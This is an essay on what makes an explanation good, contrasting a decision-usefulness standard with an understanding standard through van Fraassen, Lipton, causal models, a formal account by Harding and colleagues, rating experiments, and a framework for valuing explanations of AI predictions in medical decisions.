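# What makes an explanation good: usefulness for decisions and the growth of human understanding

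## What an explanation is and what it can be good for

An explanation is an answer to a "why" question. The asker already believes that something has happened (a wire has warped, a train is late, someone has died on the road) and wants to know why. Philosophers of science have long argued over what such an answer must contain. A separate question is what makes one answer better than another, and there are two competing standards for this. According to the decision standard, an explanation is good to the extent that it improves the choices of the person who receives it. According to the understanding standard, it is good to the extent that it extends what people understand, whether or not they can use it. The two standards often give the same verdict, but they differ on an explanation that shows people something new without changing anyone's plans, and on a familiar one that reaches someone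 just when they need it.

### The question behind an explanation

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, from his book *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) holds that a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. A why-question concerns a fact to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum, and a contrast that the speaker usually leaves unsaid. In the same book, he considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a decent answer to the last of these but doesn't explain why he chose the apple over other fruit.

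In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton calls the two halves of the contrast the fact and the foil, and argues that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between them. Suppose Smith has paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow syphilis. The true statement that Smith had syphilis explains why he developed paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, did not, but the same statement doesn't explain why Smith developed paresis and Doe, who also had syphilis, did not.

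Causal models give a more exact sense to "making a difference". A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the yes-or-no variables take the value 1 or 0. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat is well done. Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1 from outside, regardless of the knob and the igniter, perhaps with kerosene and a match. In the model, this intervention replaces the rule for the flame with "Flame = 1" and leaves the other rules unchanged. The meat is now rare, but the gas level stays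 at 3 because the change affects only what depends on the flame. This calculation supports the ordinary remark that the meat is well done because the flame was high.

Interventions also separate causes from mere signs. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but air pressure causes both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. Setting the barometer's dial at random would not change whether the storm comes, so the reading predicts the storm but does not explain it. The intervention need not be one that people can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides although no one can move the moon, and recent versions of the theory define an intervention without mentioning human action. An explanation can therefore be causal without giving its listener anything to act on.

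### One death, four explanations

Most events have many causes, which makes it hard to rank explanations by their truth. Van Fraassen quotes an example from the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a death in a road accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning.

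All four can be right. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the crash needed a careless driver, bad brakes and a blind corner all at once, and that the bleeding then killed the victim:

- Crash = Negligence × Brake defect × Shrubbery
- Haemorrhage = Crash
- Death = Haemorrhage

Setting negligence, the brake defect or the shrubbery to 0 prevents the crash. Setting the haemorrhage to 0, as a surgeon on the spot might have done, prevents the death but not the crash. Each expert has named a variable that passes the test, and nothing in the model ranks one above the others.

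Van Fraassen thinks that in a sense the four explanations cannot be added together. The planner holds the car fixed and asks what would have happened at a different corner, while the mechanic holds the corner fixed and asks about different brakes, and nobody can do both at once. This goes slightly too far, since a model with all the variables in it supports both claims, one after the other. But the model gives no reason to vary the corner rather than the brakes. That reason comes from the interests of whoever is asking.

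Van Fraassen briefly surveys philosophers who looked for an objective rule for picking out "the" cause. Lewis White Beck chose the factor that people control most, while Ernest Nagel argued that the cause is often a factor they do not control. Braithwaite chose the unknown factors, and David Bohm the most variable ones. Beck's rule is close to the decision standard and Braithwaite's to the understanding standard, so the disagreement between those standards is old. Van Fraassen concludes that science determines which factors are relevant, and context determines which of those counts as the cause.

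Requiring an explanation to be true rules out the barometer, but it still allows far too much. Lipton imagines students who blame a late essay on the Big Bang. The Big Bang is part of the essay's causal history, but citing it does not explain why the essay is late.

### Knowing that and understanding why

People who ask why something happened usually already know that it happened. Lipton observes that everyone knows the sky is sometimes blue, but few understand why. Grimm (2012), in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it occurred. One answer, with roots going back at least to Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, favours a more demanding answer, that understanding is an ability to work out correctly how things would have differed if conditions had been different.

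This second answer has the advantage that we can test for it. Two cooks may both know that the meat is well done because the flame was high. We can ask them what would have happened with the knob on low, or with the gas disconnected. If one cook answers correctly and the other can only repeat that the flame was high, both know a fact about the grill, but only the first understands it.

Lipton compares five conceptions of understanding and puts each to three tests. The first is whether the conception allows for knowing that something is so without understanding why.

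The second concerns the way a child can ask "why?" again after every answer. The same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon spins once in the time it takes to orbit the earth. This is a good explanation even for someone who has no idea why the two periods match. A conception of explanation fails if it requires every explanation to have been explained itself.

The third test concerns what philosophers call self-evidencing explanations, in which the fact to be explained is an essential part of the evidence for the explanation. For example, a galaxy's movement away from the earth explains the red shift in its light, and the red shift is an essential part of the astronomer's evidence that the galaxy is moving away. This circularity is harmless, and a conception of understanding has to permit it.

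| Conception | What it is to understand why something is so | Knowing without understanding? | Unexplained explanations? | Self-evidencing explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Having a good reason to believe it | No | No | No |
| Familiarity | Relating it to what is already familiar | Yes | No | No |
| Unification | Seeing how it fits with other things into one pattern | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
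| Necessity | Seeing that it had to happen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causes | Having information about its causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An everyday case is a counterexample to the first row. If a trustworthy computer adviser tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented, you have an excellent reason to believe it but no idea why it is fragmented.

The idea that explaining means making things familiar matters more here, because it would make an explanation in strange terms bad almost by definition. The idea is appealing because surprise often prompts people to ask why. For example, the fact that we always see the same face of the moon becomes puzzling only once people learn that the moon spins, at exactly the rate needed to keep that face toward Earth. The idea also passes the first test, since a person can know a thing and still find it strange.

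It fails the second test because it seems to imply that only familiar things, the ones people understand, can explain anything. Yet the moon's matching periods do explain, and so did gravity. Newton used gravity to account for the motions of the planets and the sea, though he admitted, in a passage that *The Scientific Image* quotes, that he had not discovered its cause.

On the third test, a surprising fact would have to serve as essential evidence for a familiar one, which Lipton finds odd. He is less certain about this than the "no" in his table suggests, since nobody has said precisely what making a thing familiar involves. The failure on the second test is enough, though. A good explanation may cite something that no one can yet explain, and its only direct evidence may be the fact it explains. An explanation can therefore be strange and still be good, but strangeness does not count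 in its favor, since a crank's theory may also have no evidence except the facts that inspired it.

Lipton prefers a causal account of explanation but acknowledges its difficulties. Philosophers don't agree on what causation is, and some explanations seem not to be causal. If you throw a bunch of sticks spinning into the air and freeze the scene, noticeably more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many ways, pointing in any compass direction, but vertical in only two. This is a fact of geometry that no intervention could change.

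### The two standards

Lipton tentatively suggests that causes explain their effects, and effects never explain their causes, because causes are handles: in principle, someone could have used them to prevent the effect. The usefulness of handles would account for the human obsession with explaining, but people have long sought explanations they can't use in this way. Nobody can alter the motion of a galaxy, yet astronomers still want to know why its light is red. Lipton compares this to the way a habit of keeping things that might be useful can end in stamp collecting. The decision standard values explanations for their practical use, while the understanding standard also values those that have none.

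Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, make the decision standard precise. On their account, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener reach his goals, and their formula compares how well he can expect to do with it and without it. The result depends heavily on what he already knows. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he already knew about the trip, or knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same reply helps him much less. The standard also explains why, in Hanson's accident, the planner's explanation suits whoever can cut back the shrubs and the carriage-builder's suits whoever makes the brakes. The listener's goals can be very abstract, such as a general ability to control a kind of event. But an answer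 that begins with "because" must still cite an actual cause, so a useful tip that cites no such cause does not count as an explanation.

The understanding standard starts from the idea that explanations are for understanding. Lipton calls understanding their intrinsic good, and treats the other things explanations help people get as a separate matter. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011) describes the good the Greeks sought as a grasp of how the parts of the world are systematically related, and the philosopher Michael Strevens holds that understanding has value in itself. By this standard, the account of the tumbling sticks is a fine explanation, although no decision depends on it. An explanation's rating depends on how much it adds to people's understanding, so a new explanation, or one in unfamiliar terms, can rate highly where a correct but well-known one rates nothing. The explanations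 from Hanson's four experts would probably rate modestly, since most people already understand that bad brakes and blind corners kill people.

Both standards normally presuppose that the explanation is true or, if it describes how a person or system reached a result, that it is faithful. A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the result and doesn't just sound plausible. Saatsi borrows Lipton's word "lovely" for an explanation that would, if true, be the better one, and remarks that conspiracy theories tend to be rather lovely in this sense.

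A story by van Fraassen shows how attractive a lovely explanation can be. A French chevalier tells a guest that he made the tower that shades his terrace 175 feet high because he built it in 1930, when Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the chevalier killed a woman he loved where the tower stands, and vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. Her explanation is much lovelier, but whether it explains the tower's height depends on what the chevalier had in mind when he chose it.

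A false explanation can improve a choice by luck. A driver who believes that Hanson's corner is haunted may slow down there and avoid a fatal crash. But that belief won't help at the next overgrown corner, and the driver will be wrong about what trimming the shrubs would do.

But an explanation doesn't have to be true in every detail. Saatsi distinguishes how much true information an explanation contains from how easily people can extract it. A deliberate simplification can lose a little true information and make the rest much easier to extract. The three-line model of the accident is a simplification of this kind, since real crashes do not follow a multiplication.

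Someone judging an explanation should ask four questions in order: who is it for, what could they do with it, what does it add to what they already understand, and is it correct? The planner's remark about the shrubbery could be for the town council or the victim's family, but only the council can cut the shrubs. If residents have been complaining about the corner for years, the remark adds little for the council, though it may be news to the family. Someone then has to find out whether the shrubs hid the road that day, and whether the driver would have stopped in time with a clear view. This check comes last because the earlier answers show which parts of the explanation have to be right. If those parts are wrong, the other three answers matter little.

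## Rating an explanation by how much it improves a choice

In van Fraassen's theory, whether an explanation is good depends on who is asking, and critics complained that he took this much too far. Harding and colleagues base their formula for the decision standard on a version of his theory that avoids this complaint.

### Can anything explain anything?

In van Fraassen's account, a why-question consists of the fact to be explained, a contrast, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. Someone who asks why blood circulates through the body, as opposed to not circulating, may want to hear that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. The fact and the contrast are the same in both cases, but the context determines which relevance relation applies.

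Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, retell their main example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, rather than on another day of that year. If the relevance relation is astral influence, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that for any two true statements, there is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other.

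Lloyd and Anderson, following the philosopher Alan Richardson, reply that this is a misreading, since van Fraassen lets context select only among scientifically relevant factors. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen would refuse the question without considering the merits of the answer. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the charge misunderstands the role of context in the theory.

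The reply succeeds against the astrology example. Kitcher and Salmon appeal to twentieth-century science when they say that the question deserves rejection. But they want relevance to be objective, and they argue that any limit strong enough to rule out "anything goes" would commit van Fraassen to the view, which he rejects, that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations. Lloyd and Anderson ask for less, accepting that someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not refuse the question.

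Harding and colleagues avoid this dispute by specifying the relation as causal dependence, defined by interventions on a causal model. On this account, astral influence does not explain Kennedy's death, because changing the positions of the planets would not have prevented it.

This still leaves too many answers, and van Fraassen gives little advice on choosing between them. He asks whether an answer is probable given what we already know, whether it favours the fact over its alternatives, and whether it makes rival answers irrelevant, but he doesn't explain how to combine these tests. Harding and colleagues point out that the test about rival answers always favours the latest link in a causal chain. In Hanson's road accident, once we know that the victim had a massive haemorrhage, the state of the brakes no longer affects the probability of death. The test would therefore rank the haemorrhage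 above the brakes even for a listener who was designing next year's carriage.

### From "because" to a choice

Harding and colleagues rank explanations by what happens after someone hears one. In their account, a listener, Bob, starts with a set of causal situations that fit what he knows, and a probability for each. A speaker, Alice, then tells him that one thing happened because of another.

Her sentence is true only when the factor she names actually contributed to the outcome. Hearing that a man takes birth control pills may make someone who knows little biology less surprised that he isn't pregnant, but the pills don't explain it. (The example goes back to Wesley Salmon, Kitcher's co-author.) If a fire had two causes, each counts as contributing, even if either would have been enough.

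Bob crosses out the situations in which the sentence is false and keeps the relative odds of the rest. Then he acts. His decision problem consists of the actions open to him, the possible causal situations, and a payoff for each pair. The better an action looks to him, the more likely he is to take it:

Chance of an action ∝ exp(β × expected payoff of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", exp is the exponential function, and β is a "rationality parameter" that measures how reliably Bob picks the better option. At β = 0 he picks at random. The larger β is, the closer he comes to always picking the option with the highest expected payoff.

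The goodness of the explanation is the difference it makes to how well he does:

Goodness = expected payoff of Bob's choice with the explanation − expected payoff of his choice without it

The payoffs are those for the actual causal situation. A positive score means the explanation helped Bob, and a negative score means he would have done better without it. Decision theorists call this kind of gain the value of information. They usually calculate it from the chooser's own beliefs, but this formula uses the true situation, which Alice knows and Bob doesn't.

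### The burnt house

A thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby, also under a thatched roof, and asks why the house caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought but doesn't know which of them causes fires. He considers four causal structures equally likely: thatch alone causes fires, drought alone does, a fire needs both, or either one is enough.

Replacing his thatched roof has a payoff of 0 in every structure. Keeping it has a payoff of +1 if drought alone causes fires, since he saves the expense and the thatch does no harm, and −1 in the other three structures. In fact, a fire needs both drought and thatch.

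With β = 1, the chance that Bob replaces his roof is 1/(1 + eˣ), where x is the payoff he expects from keeping it. Before Alice answers, x is the average of −1, +1, −1 and −1, which is −0.5, so the chance is 0.62. The answer "Because of the thatch" rules out drought alone. Keeping the roof has a payoff of −1 in every remaining structure, so x falls to −1 and the chance rises to 0.73. The answer "Because of the drought" rules out thatch alone. The probability of drought alone then rises from a quarter to a third, so x rises to −0.33 and the chance falls to 0.58.

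| What Alice says | Payoff Bob expects from keeping his roof | Chance that he replaces it | His true expected payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 | 0.62 | −0.38 | |
| "Because of the thatch" | −1.00 | 0.73 | −0.27 | +0.11 |
| "Because of the drought" | −0.33 | 0.58 | −0.42 | −0.04 |

Both answers are true, and each rules out one of four equally likely structures, so Bob learns the same amount from either. But only the answer about thatch helps him. The answer about drought is worse than no answer, because it removes one of his reasons for replacing the roof and leaves intact his only reason for keeping it.

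The example depends on Bob being a little unreliable. Keeping the roof has a negative expected payoff in every row of the table, so a perfect maximiser would always replace it, and both gains would be zero. Harding and colleagues mostly assume perfect maximisers, and they treat the thatch as the more useful answer for any positive β. With the literal update described here, the thatch is more useful only if β is also finite.

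For a perfect maximiser, an explanation has value only if it changes what he does. Suppose Bob had started out 70 percent sure that drought alone causes fires, with 10 percent on each of the other structures. Without an explanation, he would have kept his thatch. "Because of the thatch" would have made him replace it, a gain of one point, while "because of the drought" would not have changed his choice and so would have gained him nothing.

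All of these numbers also depend on the assumption that whatever set fire to the first house could set fire to Bob's. An explanation of a past event helps with a future choice only to the extent that the same causes could affect its outcome.

Alice could also just tell Bob to replace his roof. Harding and colleagues grant that someone with one definite choice to make would usually ask for a recommendation instead of an explanation. Explanations are more useful to people who have several choices ahead of them, or whose adviser doesn't know what the choices are.

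### Listening to what Alice left out

The Bob in the table takes Alice literally. The paper's own measure of goodness uses a Bob who also asks himself why she gave this answer and not another. For this he needs a model of Alice. She knows the truth, predicts how a literal Bob would react to each message, and tends to pick the one that serves him best after subtracting its cost:

Chance of a message ∝ exp(βₛ × (Bob's expected payoff after the message − cost of the message))

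The cost covers Alice's effort in producing the message and Bob's effort in processing it. βₛ measures how reliably Alice picks the best message.

Suppose that Alice always picks the best message, that both messages take the same effort, and that Bob's own β is still 1. Alice will mention the thatch whenever thatch matters, and she will mention the drought only if drought alone causes fires. If Bob knows this, he gains the same +0.11 from "because of the thatch". But if she says "because of the drought", he concludes that thatch is harmless, and the chance that he replaces his roof drops to 0.27. Since a fire needs both, he loses 0.35 instead of 0.04. Alice would never say this if she always picked the best message, but she might say it by mistake, and the mistake would do more harm to a listener who draws inferences from her choice of message than to one who doesn't.

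### Where the familiar virtues come from

Philosophers have listed many virtues that make one explanation better than another, and earlier formal definitions required some of them. Harding and colleagues try to derive the virtues from usefulness, as tendencies with exceptions.

One of these virtues is citing causes that the listener doesn't know about. Suppose Bob already knows that drought helped cause the fire. If Alice cites the drought, his beliefs and his choice don't change, at least when he takes her literally, so the gain is zero. If she says "because of the thatch" instead, the chance that he replaces his roof rises from 0.58 to 0.73.

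*Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of the account by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, uses the burnt house example to argue against Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, which requires an explanation to cite something previously unknown. Bob already knew that the roof was thatched, but "it had a thatched roof" can still be the best answer because it teaches him that thatch causes fires. Even a factor he knows to be a cause can be worth citing. If a friend is cross with him, "because you were late" lets him infer that the friend is cross about nothing else.

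Stability across conditions matters most when Alice doesn't know what Bob is deciding. She can then name the factor that would give him the most control over the outcome in a range of circumstances, an idea that Harding and colleagues turn into a scoring game. Suppose that 80 percent of summers are dry and 10 percent of houses have thatched roofs. If a fire needs both drought and thatch, Alice should mention the thatch, because changing the roof makes a difference in the 80 percent of summers that are dry, while changing the weather makes a difference for only the 10 percent of houses with thatch. If either factor is enough, she should mention the drought, because changing the weather makes a difference for the 90 percent of houses without thatch, while changing the roof makes a difference in only the 20 percent of summers that are wet.

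This reversal matches experiments that Harding and colleagues cite. People tend to name the unusual cause when an outcome needed both causes, and the usual cause when either would have been enough.

The preference for brevity comes from a penalty on longer messages. Bob finds that his milk has gone and wants to confront whoever took it. His roommates Charlie and Dana both took some. Assuming Bob takes messages literally, always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff and has no prior suspicions, the paper's payoffs give him an expected 1 point if Alice names both culprits and half a point if she names one. The longer answer is better unless its penalty is over half a point larger. At the burnt house, however, "because of the thatch and the drought" has the same effect on the literal Bob's choice of roof as "because of the thatch", so any extra penalty makes the longer answer worse.

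A message can be hard to understand for reasons other than length. If the short circuit that caused a fire was also the most noteworthy event of the year, then "the short circuit" and "the most noteworthy event of the year" name the same cause. Most people would find the second name a poor explanation of the fire because they would have to work out what it refers to. Someone who followed the news but has never heard the term "short circuit" might prefer the second name.

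The right level of detail depends partly on what else Alice could have said. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. Bob wants to buy more targets and asks Alice why it pecked. If she says "because it is scarlet", he may think that only scarlet works, since otherwise she would have chosen a broader word. If she says "because it is red", he will buy crimson targets too, but not blue ones, because if blue also worked she would have said "because it is coloured".

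Some of these derivations are more convincing than others. The preference for causes the listener doesn't already know follows almost directly from the formula, since a message that changes no beliefs can't change a choice. The preference for brevity depends on penalties that the modeller sets by hand, and a high enough penalty could justify almost any omission. Harding and colleagues also accept that for a listener with strange beliefs or interests, the best explanation may lack some of the usual virtues.

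### Do people rate explanations this way?

*Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether people rate explanations more highly when they suit the task at hand. In the first experiment, 412 people read online about 16 invented organisms and devices. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking receptors make it rise during the day to the ocean's surface, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants then rated explanations of why a specimen rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Some explanations cited its kind (it's a glenta, and glentas do this), some the cause (the receptors), and some the function (replenishing oxygen). Others were circular: "Because some things can rise to the ocean's surface."

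Everyone read the same facts. Three groups expected to make predictions afterwards about whether a new item had the same trait, based on either its kind, its internal causes or its function. A fourth group had no further task. The average ratings were:

| Task | Explanation by kind | Explanation by cause | Explanation by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from kind | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 |
| Predict from causes | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 |
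| Predict from function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| No further task | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 |

Each type of explanation scored significantly higher with its matching task than on average with the other two prediction tasks. These effects were small, explaining about 2 percent of the variance once other influences were set aside. The type of explanation mattered far more than the task. Explanations by cause and by function averaged about 7 overall, while explanations by kind averaged 3.6 and circular explanations averaged 1.9.

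It's also unclear whether people find an explanation more attractive when it matches their task. People who expected to predict from kinds rated explanations by cause just as highly as people who expected to predict from causes. People thinking about functions rated explanations by cause lower, and people thinking about causes rated explanations by function lower. Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that thinking about causes competes with thinking about functions.

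The different tasks might have led people to interpret the question differently. The researchers therefore spelled out the contrast in a second experiment (why does this refrigerator lower its temperature, as opposed to not lowering it?), in which 496 people played the assistant to a museum director. Explanations by cause received an average rating of 7.29 from people who had to find out what produces a trait, and 6.19 from people who had to find out what it is for. Explanations by function averaged 6.90 in the first group and 7.52 in the second. The task had no reliable effect on ratings of explanations by kind. The researchers excluded another 317 people, nearly two in five of those who took part, for failing a memory check, so the result applies only to fairly attentive readers.

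A third experiment, with 246 people, tested whether the tasks affected ratings merely by drawing attention to causes or functions. In a guessing game, participants saw that hints of one type, either causes or functions, led to more correct guesses about a hidden object. In a shopping game, participants attended to the same features because of how easy they were to remember, which was no help in prediction. People who had learned that causes were useful gave explanations by cause an average rating of 7.97, compared with 6.78 among people who had learned that functions were useful. Ratings of explanations by function showed no such effect. The shopping game drew attention to the features more strongly than the guessing game did, but had no significant effect on ratings. The difference between the two games' effects was only marginally significant (p = 0.098), so attention may explain part of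 the effect.

These results give some support to the decision standard as a description of how people judge explanations, though people also have preferences that hardly change with the task. Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that the results may also answer Kitcher and Salmon, since a person's task can limit what counts as relevant. But they acknowledge that a more traditional theorist could argue that there is one complete explanation, and the task affects which part of it people want to hear. Their participants were also rating explanations for their own use, whereas Alice has to judge what would be useful to Bob. The experiments don't show whether people can do that, or whether the explanations they rated highly led to better choices.

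### Useful falsehoods and bad goals

The goodness formula doesn't require an explanation to be true. Suppose Alice falsely tells Bob that thatch alone causes fires and that drought doesn't matter. If Bob takes her literally, he expects a payoff of −1 from keeping his roof, so he replaces it with a probability of 0.73. Her explanation scores +0.11, the same as the true "because of the thatch". A lie that convinced him he would lose 3 points instead of 1 by keeping the thatch would score higher, because it would raise the probability to 0.95. The rule for choosing messages doesn't exclude lies either, since it depends only on payoffs and costs.

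A defender of the decision standard can point to Bob's other decisions. Suppose he is also wondering whether to move somewhere with no droughts. In the paper's version of this choice, moving has a payoff of 0, and staying has a payoff of +1 if drought is harmless and −1 if it isn't. The lie that thatch alone causes fires would make him less likely to move (a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.62), which lowers his expected payoff by 0.35. As with the belief that Hanson's corner is haunted, the truth tends to matter more when the range of choices is wider, though a falsehood about something Bob will never act on does him no harm.

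It seems better to make truth a separate requirement. This fits the rest of the model, in which the literal Bob treats what he hears as true, though it means that usefulness is not the only thing that makes an explanation good. Without this requirement, once Bob realises that Alice will say anything that leads him to the right action, he can learn from her only which action she favours, and she might as well have given him a recommendation.

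A different problem is that the listener may have bad goals. Suppose Bob wants his house to burn down so that he can collect the insurance. Harding and colleagues model this by swapping the payoffs for keeping and replacing the roof. The explanation "because of the thatch" now makes him more likely to keep the roof, and it again scores +0.11. They use the case to show that explanations are not recommendations, since the same fact about thatch supports opposite actions.

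An explanation can be good even if it helps someone commit insurance fraud, because how well it serves its listener is a separate question from whether anyone ought to give it to him. A clear account of how a lock works is still clear when a burglar reads it. We could count the neighbours' payoffs as well as Bob's, but then we would be rating Alice's decision to speak. In the model, Alice wants only to help Bob, an assumption that Harding and colleagues say future work could drop. If Alice wanted to save the house without lying, she could say "because of the drought", which would lower the chance that the literal Bob keeps his thatch from 0.62 to 0.58.

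### Is communication the core of explanation?

Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote on their first page, thinks philosophers should look past how scientists communicate to the explanatory facts themselves. He compares a philosopher who studies communication to an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion in order to see the stars more clearly. On this view, a theory about Alice and Bob describes communication rather than the explanatory facts.

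Harding and colleagues answer that if the virtues they have derived, which are preferences for unknown causes, brevity and the right level of detail, all come from the way people talk, then a theory that ignores communication will miss much of what makes one explanation better than another. In Hanson's accident, a physician who saw the crash might have to testify about whether the driver was distracted. Describing the victim's internal injuries would be a bad answer, and the causal facts alone don't show why.

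Strevens could accept all of this and keep his view. The calculations start from a causal model, which communication doesn't supply. Someone has to find out whether fires need both thatch and drought before anyone can work out what to tell Bob. So this account takes the explanatory facts as given and is mostly a theory of which ones to pass on, which is a large part, but not all, of what people want from a theory of good explanations.

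This account is harder to apply to a scientist working alone, because she has nobody to explain things to. Harding and colleagues suggest that she is trying to become able to answer a hypothetical listener, presumably one with goals like her own. This keeps the account consistent, but the listener adds very little, because we could ask about her goals directly. In the shorter paper, they concede that people doing science ask why-questions for which they will never face a concrete decision, and that extending the framework to such questions will take more philosophical work.

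The model has another limit that matters for science. Bob may be unsure how thatch, drought and fire depend on one another, but the model assumes he has all three variables in mind before Alice speaks. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never considered, and they leave this to future work. If the house had burned because of a short circuit and Bob had never heard of electricity, none of the situations he was considering would have contained the true cause, so the current formula could not score the explanation that told him about it.

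## Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions

In the burnt house example, we could calculate the gain from each explanation because we had fixed the true causal structure, the payoffs and Bob's way of choosing. With real people, researchers have to find these things out. Most research on whether explanations improve people's decisions concerns explanations of AI predictions, such as markings on an X-ray that show which areas led a model to report a high risk of disease. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a procedure for testing such explanations. It measures an explanation's value by how much it improves performance on a specified decision problem, which is the decision standard in a form that experimenters can use.

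### How much is there to gain?

The experimenter first writes down the decision problem, including how likely each state of the world is before anyone looks at a particular case. The procedure uses three quantities. In the formulas, R is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who has the information in brackets, knows exactly how that information relates to the true state, and always picks the best action. B is the average payoff that real people get.

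- Theoretic value = R(case information) − R(prior probabilities only)
- Human-complementary value = R(case information) − R(people's unaided decisions)
- Behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

The theoretic value is the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the information about each case, such as an X-ray. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is what people gain from the explanation. Measuring it requires an experiment that assigns explanations at random.

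The theoretic value depends only on the decision problem, not on the explanation. Guo and colleagues consider this a strength because it lets researchers check whether explanations could improve decisions on a problem before recruiting participants.

Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy pays 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and we can set the payoff for no biopsy at 0.5. Suppose that 30 percent of patients have the disease. If the doctor knows nothing else, a biopsy has an expected payoff of 0.3, so the best policy is to order none and collect 0.5. Now suppose that an X-ray sorts the patients into two equal groups, one with a 55 percent risk and the other with a 5 percent risk. The best policy is to order biopsies for the high-risk group only:

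(0.5 × 0.55) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.525

The theoretic value is therefore 0.025, which is the most a doctor who already gets 0.5 can gain from any explanation of the X-ray, however clear.

This figure depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for no biopsy were 0.6, even high-risk patients would be better off without one, and the X-ray would have no value. If it were 0.2, the best policy without the X-ray would be to biopsy everyone, for a payoff of 0.3, and the X-ray would raise this to 0.375. Doctors may not agree on these payoffs, and may weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. In such situations, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the worst case over a range of payoff rules.

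Next, the experimenter finds out what doctors do unaided. Suppose they order biopsies for 80 percent of the high-risk group and nobody else. They score 0.52, so the human-complementary value is only 0.005, and an experiment would need a huge number of patients to detect such a small gain.

The human-complementary value assumes an ideal reasoner who treats people's decisions as evidence, so it can be smaller than the gap between the best payoff and the payoff people get. Suppose doctors order biopsies for exactly the wrong half of their patients. Their payoff is only 0.275, but their decisions reveal perfectly who is at high risk, so the human-complementary value is zero. An explanation that led these doctors to reverse their decisions would still add 0.25 to their payoff. Real doctors don't make errors this extreme, but some may read X-rays well and still order too many biopsies, and this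 measure can miss the benefit of correcting them.

Guo and colleagues also did the calculation for heart dysfunction, using real hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff available without the X-rays. They used a fixed rule applied to written radiology reports in place of doctors' unaided decisions. They also compared four types of explanation. Similar past cases gave the ideal reasoner more information about the disease than scores for the importance of each part of the image, but all four types gave far less than the X-rays did.

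Images make the ideal reasoner's payoff hard to estimate. No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who looked up each one in the data would seem to know every outcome. The researchers therefore group similar cases, and accept a grouping only if it works nearly as well on cases held back for testing. They warn that experiments should then show people the grouped cases too, because people who see the full image might notice something the grouping lost and do better than the supposed maximum.

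### Why an ideal reasoner doesn't need the explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and its prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who has both:

R(case information, prediction, explanation) = R(case information, prediction)

The explanation doesn't raise the ideal reasoner's expected payoff because she could have computed it herself. (The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision.) Suppose the software highlights a shadow on the X-ray. The ideal reasoner has already seen the shadow and knows that patients who have it face a 55 percent risk, so her expected payoff stays at 0.525. By the same argument, she doesn't need the model's prediction either if she has everything that went into the model.

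Unlike any doctor, this reasoner knows how every pattern in an X-ray relates to disease. A model trained on a very large number of X-rays may have learned a relationship that no doctor knows. If its explanation conveys that relationship, then under the framework it counts as help for a limited reader. The proposition also doesn't apply to Alice's explanation of the fire, because she knew which causal structure was true and Bob could not have worked that out from the thatch and the drought.

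Explanations of this kind are therefore valuable only because readers have limits. A reader may perceive the case imprecisely, and a highlighted shadow is easier to use than a whole image. A reader may also know the odds but choose unreliably, as Bob did. An explanation can help such a reader judge whether the prediction is correct and decide how far to rely on it.

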